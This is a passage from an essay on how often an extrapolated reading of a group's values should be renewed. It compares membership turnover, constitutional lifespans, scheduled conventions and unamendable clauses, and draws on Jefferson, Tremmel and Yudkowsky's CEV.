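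Extrapolation removes the practical difficulty that led Madison to this doctrine, because someone can work out what new members would want without anyone having to ratify anything. That leaves his other reason, stability, for keeping an old reading in force.

### How fast a firm's members change

Jefferson's method is simpler for a firm than for a nation. If a share *q* of the members leaves at random each year and others replace them, then (1 − *q*)ᵗ of the original members remain after *t* years. Half of them have gone when

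*t* = ln(½) / ln(1 − *q*).

| Share leaving each year | Years until half the original members have gone |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 |
| 5% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.1 |

Jefferson's nineteen years correspond to an annual turnover of about 3.6%. A firm that loses 10% of its people each year would need a new reading about three times as often as his imaginary society.

People seldom leave at random, however. Suppose a firm has 100 posts. In 50 of them people stay until they retire, and in the other 50 a fifth of the people leave each year. Overall turnover is still 10%, but after 6.6 years about 61 of the original 100 people remain, and at least 50 remain until the long-serving staff start to retire. So the yearly turnover rate alone is a poor guide to when a firm should consult its people again.

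How long a reading holds also depends on how fast the group grows. Tremmel proposes watching for the "generational change point", when there are as many people who became voters after a constitution's adoption as surviving voters from that time. In a population of constant size, this comes when half the original voters have gone, as in Jefferson's calculation. It comes sooner in a growing population. If a firm loses 10% of its original people each year while its total staff grows by 20% a year, there are as many newcomers as survivors after about 2.4 years.

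All these figures measure turnover in people. If a firm hires people like those it loses, a reading of its values can still hold after its whole staff has been replaced. A group's values can also change while its members stay the same. Jefferson, in an 1816 letter that Tremmel quotes, gave a reason for revising constitutions that had nothing to do with deaths: institutions "must go hand in hand with the progress of the human mind". The half-life of a membership is best used as a date for checking a reading, which may well still be accurate.

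The three views give different reasons for checking. On the present-member view, a reading loses its authority as the people behind it leave. On the future-member view, a reading relies on a forecast of who will join, and each year brings better evidence about those people. Turnover would never weaken the authority of a reading that included everyone who would ever join, but nobody can make one. On the institution view, a new reading is due when the rules, the record or the circumstances have changed, and departures don't matter in themselves.

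### One reading, repeated readings or continuous updating

The club with the wood illustrates how much the timetable matters. It again starts with 60 members who favour selling the wood and 40 who favour keeping it open. Each year ten members leave at random and ten join, of whom eight favour a lease and two favour keeping the wood open. Nobody changes their mind, and the extrapolation is based only on whoever is a member at the time. The table gives the expected numbers.

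| Year | Sell | Lease | Keep open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 49 | 15 | 36 |
| 5 | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 37 | 31 |
| 10 | 21 | 52 | 27 |

Selling loses its majority by year two and its lead by year six. A club that never updates its first reading will still be committed to selling in year ten, when only 21 members want to. A club that takes a new reading every five years will find a narrow lead for selling in year five and switch to a lease in year ten, four years late. A club that updates continuously will switch in year six.

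Keeping one reading permanently lets everyone plan and removes any reason to recruit supporters before a later one. Defenders of a permanent reading can also try to make the first reading account for more of the future. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to act early on later regrets: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But he noted that the AI's decisions would be among the main forces shaping the future it consulted, and he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

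He didn't want the first reading to last permanently in any case. He hoped CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". As people became wise enough for their ordinary decisions to match what they would want on reflection, their direct votes would take over.

Continuous updating follows the members most closely, but its result may never settle. In year five the three options are within four members of one another, and a few chance arrivals could change the result from month to month. The club might advertise the wood for sale in March, offer a lease in April and withdraw it in May. González-Ricoy points out that some work people do for their successors, such as developing low-carbon technology, takes decades of consistent effort, and people have less reason to begin if they expect the next government to stop it.

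These are good reasons not to act on every fluctuation, but they don't show that continuous readings are wrong. If the members keep changing, the club may have no final set of values to discover. The club could keep updating its reading and replace its standing answer only when another option leads by ten members. The lease would then become the standing answer in year seven instead of year six, and a swing of two or three people would not change the answer.

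Repeated readings let people plan between known dates. Apart from the delay, their main drawback is that some members never get consulted. If the club takes a reading every seven years, someone who joins just after one has only a 48% chance of still belonging at the next. Tremmel discusses a similar complaint about Jefferson's scheme, that a person who comes of age the day after a vote has to wait nineteen years. He answers that one group with a long wait is better than many generations with no say, and that ordinary elections also make some young people wait. His answer is reasonable for nations, where most people live to see the next vote, but less so for clubs and firms with fast turnover.

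Once the club sells the wood to a builder, later readings can't undo the sale, so the first reading is final in practice even if the club calls it provisional. The club could require two readings in a row to favour any step it can't reverse. Tremmel quotes a comparable rule for amending Norway's constitution, under which members of parliament propose an amendment before a general election and a later parliament decides on it after the election. If the club's readings were seven years apart, the second would favour a lease and stop the sale. If they were five years apart, selling would still lead by about three members in year five, and the sale would go through a year before the lease took the lead. The gap therefore has to be long enough for the membership to change substantially.

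### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are the nearest thing nations have to a standing reading of their values. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts the mean lifespan since 1789 at 17 years.

The match with Jefferson's number seems to be a coincidence. He wanted every constitution to expire on schedule as its makers died, but real ones vary widely in how long they last and often end for reasons unrelated to generations. In the 2007 version of the paper, Elkins and colleagues count wars and other crises among the dangers, and treat the ambition of presidents and other executives as a main threat. If a general tears up a constitution after five years, that does not show that the nation's values have changed. France has had fifteen constitutions,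 but Napoleon's civil code, though heavily amended, has stayed in force under emperors, kings and republics.

The book's more useful finding is that constitutions tend to last longer if they include the important social and political groups, are fairly easy to amend or reinterpret, and are detailed. Tremmel reports that the least inclusive constitutions in the study have a life expectancy of 14 years and the most inclusive 69. The data cover 935 constitutions, but they don't prove that inclusion causes the difference. A country calm enough to bring all its factions into the drafting may have been likely to keep its constitution anyway.

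The United States is the obvious exception. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on research by Ginsburg and Melton and quotes their view that the American constitution fails on all three counts, since a small group adopted it, it isn't very detailed and it is extremely hard to change. Americans have amended it on only 18 occasions, counting the ten amendments of the Bill of Rights as one. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and The Local gives 316 amendments in 67 different years, or roughly one year in three. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the research, but that doesn't affect the number of amendments.

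Norway's experience is evidence against Madison's fear that people would lose respect for a constitution that was revised often. But Norway isn't quite a case of continuous updating, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in parliament as well as the intervening election, and it may not contradict the constitution's principles or spirit. Norwegians have often revised the details while treating the core as fixed.

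The findings also suggest that a text can survive for reasons that have little to do with how well it expresses people's values. Elkins and colleagues find that detail helps a constitution last. González-Ricoy, who asks instead how well a constitution will suit later generations, recommends abstract principles because judges can adapt them as circumstances change. Both may be right, since a detailed text gives people less to fight over and a vague one can fit many different opinions. If the club's charter says that the wood should "benefit the public", members may agree with it for centuries because it hardly commits them to anything. González-Ricoy concedes that abstract wording also gives more power to unelected judges.

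### Votes on a timetable

Fourteen American states come closer to Jefferson's idea. According to Tremmel, their legislatures must regularly ask voters whether to call a constitutional convention. Eight ask every twenty years, four every ten, one every sixteen and one every nine. If voters say no, the old constitution stays in force, which avoids the gap in government that Madison feared.

Michigan asks its voters every sixteen years whether to hold a constitutional convention. They refused in 1978, 1994 and 2010 (Hope, 2023, *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*), and again on 3 November 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026, *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan*). The constitution is 63 years old (House, 2026, *Michigan elections*), so anyone who was 21 when voters adopted it is now about 84. Voters have repeatedly declined to start again,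 even as almost the whole electorate has changed.

These refusals are better evidence of agreement than silence, but they don't show that voters endorse every clause. Some voters may dislike parts of the constitution and fear that a convention would make it worse. Michigan also allows amendments to single clauses, so people who want one change don't need to reopen the whole document.

Voters elsewhere have sometimes approved a convention. Tremmel cites a count of 72 votes on whether to call one, up to 1970, of which 29 succeeded. Only 21 conventions took place, because incumbent governments or legislatures resisted the other eight. Jefferson expected a power of repeal to meet similar obstacles. Partly for this reason, Tremmel would have a reform commission meet automatically about every 25 years. It would take no more than a year and propose changes to particular clauses, which would then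 go through the ordinary amendment procedure. But if that procedure requires a very large majority, good proposals may still fail.

A sunset clause goes further than a scheduled vote, since it makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless people renew it. Tremmel rejects sunset constitutions because they might leave a generation with no constitution. González-Ricoy accepts that a sunset clause could suit, for example, a limit on emissions that new technology might make obsolete in thirty years. But he thinks such clauses do most harm to rules that protect future generations, because those rules work only if people can rely on them for a long time. Sunset clauses can also restrict the people they are supposed to free, who may be happy with their constitution and not want the expense of adopting it again. He prefers regular conventions, provided the old text stays in force unless a broad and careful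 process, ending in a referendum, replaces it.

An extrapolation needs a similar rule for when a new reading gives no clear answer. If the old reading lapses, the group has nothing to act on, but if it continues, the earlier members' values prevail whenever the new reading is unclear. It seems better to let the old reading continue for ordinary business and lapse for anything irreversible, so that a club with no clear view keeps mowing the paths but doesn't sell the wood.

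### Whether an early reading may bind later ones

While considering whether programmers should look at the outcome of CEV before letting the AI act, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. The question applies equally to an early reading of a group's values that has power over a later one.

Yet he also imagined a permanent veto of this kind. The system that replaced CEV might adopt a bill of rights and impose it on every later system, "forever, even if we change our minds later." He suggested that people might be so appalled by certain possibilities that they would limit their descendants' freedom to prevent them. He wouldn't write the bill himself, but he thought a reflective humanity might dare to.

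The comparison with Ulysses at the mast may justify holding careless politicians to a carefully made constitution, but not letting an earlier extrapolation of a group's values bind a later one. Both extrapolations describe what people would want after full reflection, and the later one may be based on more knowledge.

The case for binding later members to an earlier reading is stronger when that reading protects how later ones are made, for instance by stopping Yudkowsky's selfish 80% from excluding everyone else. A rule against expelling, killing or indoctrinating members to change the next reading would leave later members free to decide everything else.

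Since the Second World War, permanent clauses in constitutions have protected the system of government more often than basic rights. Tremmel cites a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found clauses that no procedure can amend in 28% of 735 past and present constitutions. Among those in force since the war, fewer than 30% protected basic rights. The protected system of government was usually a republic, but in some countries it was a monarchy. Protecting a republic may help later citizens choose their rulers, whereas protecting a monarchy prevents them from replacing it.

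Germany's unamendable protection of human dignity is the kind of permanent rule Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind. But the American founders also limited amendments, so that none could end the slave trade before 1808. Iran's 1979 constitution makes the Islamic character of its political system unalterable, and Tremmel points out that most Iranians alive forty years later had not been born when it came into force. Young Iranians who want to change this have no lawful way to do so, and those who protested in 2009 met a brutal crackdown.

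Some countries protect a new constitution from change for a limited time. Greece forbids revising its constitution within five years of the last revision. Portugal has a similar five-year rule, but four fifths of its parliament can lift it early. Tremmel finds temporary protection easier to justify than permanent protection because it gives a settlement time to work without silencing later generations. The club could protect public access to the wood in the same way for seven years. By then about half of the members who agreed to the protection would have left, and their replacements could decide whether to renew it.
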